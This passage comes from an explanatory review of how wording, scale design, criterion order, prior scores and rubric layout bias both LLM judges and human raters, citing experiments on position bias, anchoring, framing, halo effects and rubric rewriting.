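Changing the number of levels doesn't remove position bias. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with two, three, five and nine levels. They measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge picks every position equally often and 1 when it always picks the same one. For five of the six judges, V was lowest with three or five levels. Gemma-3-27B had a V of 0.172 with two levels, which corresponds to picking one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. Its V was 0.066 with three levels, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine.

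Part of the increase in bias from five to nine levels comes from a change in datasets. The nine-level average covers only SummEval and HANNA, where the bias was already stronger than in the other two datasets. The published test statistics imply a V of about 0.15 for Gemma-3-27B on those two datasets with five levels. On the same two datasets, five of the six judges were still more biased with nine levels than with five.

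Judges may also use only part of a scale. *Autorubric* includes a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, in which Gemini 3 Flash rated user satisfaction on four levels:

| Level | Reference labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Very dissatisfied | 20 | 19 |
| Somewhat dissatisfied | 33 | 12 |
| Somewhat satisfied | 28 | 8 |
| Very satisfied | 19 | 61 |

The judge chose both middle levels less often than they appear in the reference labels, and nearly all the extra ratings elsewhere were at the top level. Across the four graded criteria, it matched the reference label only 38–58% of the time and came within one level 85–93% of the time. Position bias is unlikely to explain the skew toward the top, because the software shuffled the levels. The reference labels could be too harsh, since a language model wrote them along with the conversations. However, a second round of annotation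 on half the items agreed fairly well with the satisfaction labels (weighted kappa 0.78).

Other judges cluster around different scores. In experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of responses a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4. An evaluator should therefore compare a judge's distribution of scores with human scores before assuming that it avoids the middle or favours the top.

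### Judging criteria together or separately

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in such prompts and found that a criterion's position detectably affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80.

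The order of the criteria can distort a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Qwen3.5-9B scored the stories about 0.8 points higher for engagement when that criterion came first than when it came fourth. If the stories scored higher for engagement than for coherence, the order of the criteria might explain the difference.

One possible cause is that earlier verdicts influence later ones. A language model generates each piece of text based on what it has already written, including its previous scores. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that read images as well as text and choose between two responses. The judges were more likely to prefer the same response on every criterion when they assessed all the criteria in one call, even though the prompt told them to treat each criterion independently.

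Neither experiment isolates the influence of one verdict on the next. In a joint call, the judge also reads all the criteria before it writes anything, and the order of that list could affect its scores directly. Researchers could separate the two effects by inserting a false verdict for the first criterion and measuring whether the second verdict changes.

Separate calls prevent verdicts from influencing one another, but the judge can still form a general impression of the response in each call. Separate calls also don't always improve accuracy. Across twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they lowered macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, by 3.0 points when judges had to explain their verdicts and by 0.2 points when they didn't.

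It is also unclear whether LLM judges are more prone to halo effects than people are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay scoring, meaning the tendency of a rater's scores for different traits to move together more than the essays' quality explains. The planned comparison suggested a stronger halo in LLM judges than in the less halo-prone group of human raters. But when the researchers analysed judges and people together on two sets of essays, the judges showed less halo than the people. On one set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. In an analysis without the judges, the same human raters' halo values were between 0.00 and 0.26, so halo figures from different analyses are not comparable.

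### Earlier scores in the prompt

A judge may also see an earlier evaluation of the response. For example, some systems ask a model to revise its answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt can still include the record of previous attempts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this record affects the new score. Anchoring occurs when an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one.

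The researchers used 20 answers of moderate to good quality, covering summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored the same answers from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

1. The prompt contained no information about earlier attempts.
2. A note said that the answer was a revision.
3. The note also gave an attempt number and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it contained no information about the answer. The table compares the third condition with the first:

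| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Measured in standard deviations of each judge's scores, the drop was largest for Llama 3.2 3B (0.71) and GPT-4.1 (0.67). Changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made little difference.

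The judges did not always behave as classic anchoring would predict. For one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note, but it made little difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign that the answer had a flaw, which would be sensible if the score were genuine. The attempt number may also have lowered the average, since it appeared only alongside the prior score.

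Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1, and the results depended on the task. In numeric scoring, which they tested on just one summary, the full note lowered the score by 0.43 points. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63, and telling it to disregard the note left the drop nearly unchanged at 0.46.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. On 219 messages, a note with a wrong earlier label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the note was present. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear improvement. On another 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without a note, 23.0% with a note that mentioned only a revision, and 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. The earlier label seems to have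 caused most of the harm here, rather than the mention of a revision.

The most direct remedy is to remove earlier scores from the prompt. This isn't always desirable for scored reference answers, which some evaluators include to show the judge what a given level looks like. Li, Dou and colleagues found that a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4 moved several judges' scores towards that number. A reference answer labelled 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, but generally improved the correlation with human ratings.

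### Which effects can change a ranking

A bias that shifts every response equally leaves the ranking intact. Suppose model A's responses deserve an average of 4.2 out of 5 and model B's deserve 4.0:

| Judge's behaviour | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 4.2 | 4.0 | A |
| Lowers every score by 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | A |
| Lowers only A's scores by 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | B |
| Gives every good response a 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Tie |

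The general rule is:

measured gap = true gap + (bias in A's score − bias in B's score)

A bias that shifts both models' scores equally cancels out when the models are compared. But if the pass mark is 4.0, for example, a judge that lowers every score can fail two models that would otherwise pass.

A judge's general leniency comes closest to shifting all scores equally, but even this shift can vary. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash scored three research assistants higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both judges ranked the assistants in the same order because the differences in leniency were too small to close the gaps between the assistants' scores.

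The effect of prior scores depends on which responses have them. If all responses have the same note, most of the drop may cancel out, but the experiment used only one answer per task, so it can't show whether good and bad answers lose the same number of points. If model A's answers are revisions and model B's are first attempts, the judge penalises only A, as in the third row of the table.

Kim and colleagues found that reversing the scale on BiGGen Bench left the model rankings of five of the seven judges unchanged. One of the five was Gemma-4-31B, even though its agreement on individual scores fell by 12 percentage points. For the other two judges, the top-ranked model changed. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result less dependent on either one, but requires a second run.

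The order of the score levels can also change which response wins. When Xu and colleagues compared one fixed order with the average over ten balanced orders, the highest-scoring of four responses changed on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall position bias, but its winner changed on 21–38% of prompts. A judge with no position bias on average can therefore still score individual responses differently under different orders.

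When scores cluster at the top of the scale, they mostly create ties. In the satisfaction test, Gemini 3 Flash gave "very satisfied" to all 19 responses that deserved it and to 27 of the 28 that deserved "somewhat satisfied". It could separate good responses from bad ones but hardly ever separated good ones from excellent ones.

*Autorubric* by default shuffles the levels separately for each response, which stops the judge's position bias from always favouring the same score. However, two equally good responses may then get different scores because the levels were in different orders. These differences tend to average out over many responses, but not when only two are compared. Scoring every response under the same few orders and averaging the results avoids this problem.

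## How wording and layout change the scores human raters give

### Framing in choices and descriptions

Evaluators often use human scores as the standard for an LLM judge, but wording and layout affect people too. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about lives lost:

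| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two descriptions are equivalent, because saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the different choices by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life adds a little less to how large either one seems. Saving 200 people for certain then seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600.

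The psychologist David Mandel objected that the effect might come from ambiguous language, since a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the experiment with the word "exactly" added and still found the effect. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications lists four successful replications of *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, one with more than 7,200 participants.

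Grading rarely involves gambles, though. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes the framing of gambles from attribute framing, in which people evaluate something after reading a favourable or unfavourable description of one of its properties. Rubrics are closer to attribute framing. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat".

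The difference shrank when people tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which people combine their impressions from the label and the taste. Suppose someone would rate the beef 8 out of 10 from the "lean" label alone, 5 from the "fat" label alone, and 6 from the taste alone. If the label and the taste count equally, the ratings become 7 and 5.5, and the gap falls from 3 points to 1.5.

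A human rater who has read a response is in a similar position to someone who tasted the beef in Levin and Gaeth's study. The model therefore predicts that a criterion's tone will matter less when the response clearly shows whether the criterion is met, as with listing symptoms, than when the criterion is vague, as with helpfulness. Levin and Gaeth did not test this prediction on graders.

### Opposite questions and numbered scales

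Survey respondents don't always give opposite answers to opposite questions. For example, more people say that something should not be allowed than say that it should be forbidden. Donald Rugg reported this asymmetry in 1941, and Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later studied it.

Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute this to people who don't care either way. In four experiments with a total of 1,008 German adults, they found support for the idea that such people reject both "forbid" and "allow". Suppose that 30 of 100 people want to forbid cigarette advertising, 40 want to allow it and 30 are indifferent:

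| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government forbid it? | 30 | 70 |
| Should the government allow it? | 40 | 60 |

A newspaper could report either that 30% want the advertising banned or that 60% don't want it allowed. The gap comes entirely from the 30 people who answered "no" to both questions, not from anyone changing their mind.

Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, offers a different explanation. In her experiments, the "forbid" and "allow" questions measured similar attitudes equally well, but people translated those attitudes into "yes" and "no" differently for each question. On this account, "no, don't forbid it" is not equivalent to "yes, allow it".

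Question wording also affects how people judge writing. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, asked people to rate how readable texts were. The raters were more likely to disagree with a negative description of a text than to agree with a positive one, so texts got better ratings when the question was worded negatively. Each wording gave reliable answers, so a reliability check would not have revealed the difference.

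The numbers on a scale can also change how people interpret its labels. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Both versions of the scale had 11 points and ran from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but one was numbered 0 to 10 and the other −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people chose one of the six lowest points, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. With both scales converted to 0–10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

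Schwarz and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 101 students rated either themselves or their parents on success and childhood happiness. The numbers had the same effect. It was no stronger when students rated themselves, which suggests that a dislike of giving oneself a negative number was not the main cause. The researchers instead propose that people take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it is labeled 0, and outright failure when it is labeled −5.

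A third experiment supports this explanation. Twenty-two students read another person's survey answers and guessed how many times that person had visited the doctor in the past month. They guessed an average of 1.0 visits when the person had rated their satisfaction with their health as 1 on the 0–10 scale, but 2.2 when the rating was −4, the same position on the −5 to +5 scale. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz et al., 1994) later found that people also rated politicians more favourably on a −5 to +5 scale than on a 0–10 scale, both by mail and by telephone, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the scale.

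Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to use negative numbers only when the low end of a scale means the opposite of the high end. This suggests that raters scoring clarity from −2 to +2 could reserve the lowest scores for misleading answers, while raters using a scale from 0 to 4 would be more likely to give those scores to answers that merely lack clarity.

### Rater effects and the layout of a rubric

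Education researchers use the term "rater effects" for consistent patterns in a rater's scores that don't come from the work being rated. Severity is a tendency to score lower than a reference standard, and leniency is a tendency to score higher. Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920 after noticing that ratings of the same man's intelligence, industry and reliability were suspiciously similar, as if a general impression of him had influenced them all. Central tendency is overusing the middle of a scale.

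In the example below, raters score two essays from 0 to 6 for ideas, structure and spelling:

| Rater | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Severe by one point | 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Strong halo | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Moves scores one point towards 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

The severe rater and the one who favours the middle of the scale give essay A the same scores, so a researcher needs both strong and weak essays to tell the two effects apart.

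A rubric's layout can produce scores that look like a halo effect. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test that about 87,000 Western Australian schoolchildren took each year. About 200 trained raters scored the children's stories on nine criteria, and the total scores clustered near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a child who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of the children had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. Their reading and mathematics results showed no such clusters.

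The rubric was a grid in which seven of the nine criteria had the same eight levels, from 0 to 7. Raters also had to make an overall judgment of each story, so the obvious explanation was a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the score on every criterion. To test this, Humphry and Heldsinger ran a trial with 632 stories in which each rater scored only one criterion, so nine people contributed to each child's total. The pattern persisted, and the researchers concluded that a general impression was not the main cause. But the nine raters could each have formed a similar impression of the story, so the trial is better evidence against one score influencing the next than against a halo effect.

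The researchers then found that some of the rubric's descriptions overlapped. For instance, a story with "a beginning and a complication" earned a 2 for form, and almost any such story also had the "two or more connected ideas" that earned a 2 for organisation. Rewriting the descriptions to remove the overlap reduced the apparent halo only modestly in a trial with 300 stories.

The remaining explanation was that the criteria all had the same number of levels. If a criterion has more levels than raters can distinguish, they need some other basis for choosing between them, such as the overall standard of the story. If it has too few, they can't record differences they see. Humphry and Heldsinger's team compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion only as many levels as they could tell apart, which was seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The clusters had appeared in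 five consecutive years under the old rubric, and in none of the three years that followed.

The smoother totals don't prove that halo disappeared. A rater who thinks a story is middling might give it 3 out of 6 for vocabulary and 1 out of 2 for paragraphing. One general impression can therefore determine every score and still produce different numbers, which can blur the clusters. The new rubric also replaced some of the criteria as well as changing the number of levels. In a separate study, its scores correlated at 0.92 with a ranking from judges who compared stories in pairs. This is good evidence that the new rubric works, but it can't show an improvement without a matching figure for the old one.

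The old rubric had a slightly higher reliability index than the new one (0.96 versus 0.94). Halo inflates this kind of index because it makes scores on different criteria more similar. An evaluator who compared the rubrics only on internal reliability would have kept the old grid.

### Screen design in data labelling

AI developers also rely on human raters to label data, often through a web page that presents one item at a time. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the design of that page affects the labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five designs. Everyone read the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet under each design:

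| Design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

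The share of hate speech was a quarter higher under the fourth design than under the first. The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the lowest shares of both labels. Question order also mattered, especially when people labelled the whole batch twice. They judged 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second, possibly because they were tired by then. An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) found a larger order effect for hate speech, with 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

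Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across designs. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of designs was only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement would occur even between two groups using the same design, because a majority of three people is noisy. The experiment had no such pair of groups, so it can't show how much. The differences in overall shares are stronger evidence because they rest on about 9,000 labels per design.

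The design also affected models trained on the labels. The researchers trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each design and compared their predictions on new tweets. For offensive language, the four models trained on split-screen labels agreed closely with one another (alpha 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). Screen layout could affect an LLM judge trained on human scores in the same way.

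These results don't show which design is best, because there are no independently correct labels for hate speech. The single-screen raters may have missed some cases, or the others may have labeled too much as hate speech.

### Severity in people and in LLM judges

Since people and LLM judges both have rater effects, researchers can measure them with the same methods. *LLM Judges as Raters*, by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, does this for essay scoring. It is a preregistered audit, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five of them show the range of results:

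| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on average, although all twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but was among the three most severe judges. As with Kendall's tau, a judge's correlation isn't affected if the judge is uniformly too harsh.

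Switching to the next version of a judge could also change the scores substantially. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its students' writing appear to get much worse.

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, with no record of who marked what, so the zero point in the table is uncertain, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on it. To compare that spread with differences between human raters, Sunkavalli used ASAP, a collection of English school essays scored by two trained raters. Across four sets of essays, the two human averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, while the averages of 11 LLM judges spanned 15–33%. The range of 11 averages tends to be wider than the gap between two, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was still 8 to 15 times that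 of the human averages.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models in general, because the human raters had trained on a common standard while the LLM judges had only a written guide. If several people shared the role of each "rater", as often happens in large marking programmes, their individual differences would also partly cancel out. Untrained people with the same written guide would make a fairer comparison.

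Rewording the rubric sometimes changed which judges were strictest. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges' order of severity stayed nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. For the English rubrics, tau was only 0.56, which means that about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges switched order, assuming no ties. Evaluators can't assume that a judge that is stricter than others under one wording will also be stricter under another.

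The judges also appeared to avoid extreme scores. On the ENEM essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because some essays land in the top fifth when a human rater is too generous, and an accurate judge would score those lower. Sunkavalli avoided this on the ASAP essays by using one human rater's scores to sort them and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. Two of the four essay sets still showed the pattern, one did not, and one showed the reverse.

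Subtracting a judge's average error therefore reduces misclassification but doesn't eliminate it. With a pass mark of 600, essays that the human reference passed but the severe judge Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the sample. After a correction based on 100 human-scored essays, that share fell to 10%. But wrongly passed essays rose from 1% to 16% of the sample, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of it.

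### Similar effects and different causes

People and LLM judges react to several of the same changes:

| Change | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a yes/no question | Often answer "no" to both "forbid" and "allow" | GPT-5's contradictions were mostly double "no" answers, but Llama models leaned towards "yes" |
| Changing the numbers on a scale | Rated their success higher on a scale from −5 to +5 | Agreed less with their earlier scores when 1 meant "excellent" |
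| Changing the order of questions | Labelled fewer tweets as hate speech when that question came second | Gave a criterion different scores in different positions |
| Scoring each criterion separately | The halo-like pattern persisted | Halo roughly halved |

The last row comes from the trial by Humphry and Heldsinger and from a smaller test in Sunkavalli's audit. In the audit, the median halo of six inexpensive LLM judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they scored each quality of an essay in a separate call. The two results may not conflict, because Humphry and Heldsinger used a different measure, clustering in total scores.

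In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger a known human bias. All 30 biases they tested, including framing, appeared in at least some of the models. The researchers think models probably acquire human biases from the human writing and feedback used in training.

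That is plausible, but a model could learn the pattern of people's answers without sharing the process behind them. If Hippler and Schwarz are right, people answer "no" twice because they are indifferent. GPT-5 might give the same answers because its training made "no" more likely in response to questions about harmful text. Likewise, tiredness may be why people's second batch of labels differed from their first, but it can't explain why a criterion's position in a prompt affects an LLM judge's score.

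The effect of wording can also differ in direction between human raters and LLM judges. The raters in the experiment by Kamoen and colleagues judged texts more favourably when the question was negative, whereas Pol and Xie's LLM judges gave lower scores under a rubric that focused on deficits. These results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the deficit rubric may have been stricter. Still, an evaluator shouldn't use results from people to predict whether a wording will raise or lower an LLM judge's scores.

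Researchers could test whether an effect has the same cause in people and models by finding a condition that weakens it in people and checking whether that condition also weakens it in models. In Levin and Gaeth's experiment, wording mattered less to consumers who tasted the product. In a similar test, an LLM judge could apply positive and negative versions of a criterion, first to a short summary of a response and then to the full response. If the judge resembles those consumers, the wording should matter less when it has the full response. But this would only show that both combine a description with other evidence, which many different processes could do.

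## How rubric edits change agreement between judges and people

Human raters and LLM judges can react differently to the same wording, so a better rubric won't necessarily bring their scores closer together. Most experiments on rubric edits give the edited rubric only to the judge and compare its scores with human scores from existing datasets, whose raters used the original rubric. If agreement rises, the judge has moved closer to scores that people gave under different instructions. These experiments can't show how those people would have responded to the edits.

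### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on student essays and on chatbots' responses to instructions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each essay on several traits, such as ideas and organisation. In the "separate" condition, the judge scored one trait per call using the original descriptions. The "edited" condition also used separate calls, but added background on how the essays were marked and three example essays with high, medium and low scores. The table shows Kendall's tau with human scores on a persuasive writing task:

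| Trait | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every trait. They lowered Llama's on four traits, and the drop was statistically significant for organisation, word choice and sentence fluency. Llama's agreement started much higher and the two judges finished about level, so GPT-4o may have had more to gain. On two other essay tasks, the additions helped GPT-4o on every trait, while Llama's agreement barely changed on one task and improved slightly on the other. An evaluator who tunes a rubric on one judge therefore can't assume that the changes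 will help another.

Separate calls made the most difference in the instruction-following test, where the judges answered a list of yes/no questions about each response. Answering the questions in separate calls instead of one joint call raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.445. In joint calls, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". Adding examples to the separate calls changed little, perhaps because the examples used different questions from the ones the judge had to answer.

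Huynh and colleagues also suggest that complex rubrics reduce agreement. On the persuasive task, the rubric for the overall score combines many considerations, and GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people less (tau of 0.437) than most of its trait scores did. On the other two tasks, which had simpler overall rubrics, the overall scores usually agreed better. But Llama's overall scores on the persuasive task had a tau of 0.576, higher than any of its trait scores, so complexity can't fully explain the differences.

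In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open-weight judges either the full rubric or little more than the scale and the names of any traits to score. When the judges gave a single overall score, the full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's weighted kappa with human scores from 0.533 to 0.601, and the other four judges' agreement also rose. When the prompt covered six traits, the full rubric lowered Llama 70B's kappa from 0.321 to 0.235, although agreement rose slightly for two of the other judges. With three traits, the full rubric lowered agreement for all five judges.

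The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. If so, sending each full description in its own call should prevent the loss, but they did not test this.

### Plain and elaborate grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared a plain method with several elaborate ones. In the plain method, the judge received the experts' rubric and gave a score in one call. The alternatives were:

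- **Rewriting:** a model expanded the rubric with an evaluator persona, more detailed rules and a required output format.
- **Splitting:** the judge scored parts of the rubric, and software combined the results.
- **Optimising:** software searched for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic examples.

Five judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, released in 2024 and 2025, scored four sets of expert-graded material. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the scale:

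| Material | Plain | Rewritten | Split | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The plain method had the lowest error, alone or tied, in 15 of the 20 combinations of judge and material. The report's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the main judges with weaker models that used the same plain rubric, so it mostly measures the benefit of a better model.

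Some of the elaborate methods may have failed for technical reasons. With the optimised prompt, four of the five judges had the same error (0.188) on the DNA logs. This would be surprising if they were weighing the evidence independently, and suggests that the prompt pushed them all to give the same scores. Such a failure is a good reason to test an optimised prompt before using it, but it is weak evidence on whether detail is harmful in general.

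Splitting also helped the smaller judges on the biology answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each required item separately, its error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse this way. The set had only 48 answers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Even a plain rubric gives judges much more guidance than no rubric. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-weight models recommend treatments for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same models then rated the recommendations, with and without a patient-specific rubric that three diabetes specialists had checked. The study included 82,944 rating sessions, each covering seven questions.

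The average score for each question was between 74 and 78 out of 100 without the rubric, and between 27 and 66 with it. The largest drop was for cost-effectiveness, which depended on Korean insurance rules that the raters might not have known. On all seven questions, recommendations by Gemma-4 scored higher than those by Qwen-3.5 without the rubric and lower with it.

The models had written half of the recommendations with access to clinical reference documents, which should have made them better. The rubric widened the score gap between these and the other recommendations from 10–17 points to 20–72 points. This doesn't prove that the rubric made the ratings more accurate, because the reference documents and the rubric covered the same criteria, so a recommendation that followed the documents would do well under the rubric. Raters with the rubric also gave each element 0, 1 or 2, while raters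 without it chose a number from 0 to 100, and this difference could explain some of the wider gap.

Baek and colleagues had no clinicians' scores to compare with the models' ratings. In a small test from *iRULER* (2026), an LLM's total essay scores agreed better with those of two English-writing tutors when the LLM used a rubric (weighted kappa 0.88) than when it did not (0.76).

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

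When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. An evaluator could therefore use their disagreements to find and repair weak criteria, without paying for new human scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea, having fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Their panel consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

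1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into short clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, which stayed as they were.
2. The judges marked each clause as passed, failed or not applicable on a fifth of the items.
3. Han and Kim calculated how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed about each clause.
4. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per rubric and never more than half. It saw the judges' reasons and the items that had divided them. Where possible, the new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

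The judges then scored the remaining items under six versions of the rubric, which took 129,770 requests across three datasets. These are the results for SummEval, where three experts had rated each news summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance:

| Version of the rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, presented as a list of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
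| List with the disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List with randomly chosen other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Prompts from an existing judging method, G-Eval | 0.541 | 0.506 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The true effect could be slightly positive or negative, but an improvement much larger than 0.02 is unlikely.

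The version with randomly chosen clauses is a control, because almost any edit that adds examples or explanation might make judges more consistent, whether or not they had disagreed about the clause. The same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses that the procedure had not selected. Alpha was 0.074 higher with the disputed clauses rewritten than with the control clauses. Examples alone can't explain the gain, because more of the control clauses had received them (16 of 23, against 12 of 23 disputed clauses, across all datasets). Disagreement on one set of items was therefore a useful guide to where an edit would increase consensus on another set.

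The control version had the highest agreement with experts in the table, even though its alpha was close to the original's. On all three datasets, rewriting the disputed clauses led to lower agreement with people than rewriting the control clauses, but the differences were small and all three intervals included zero.

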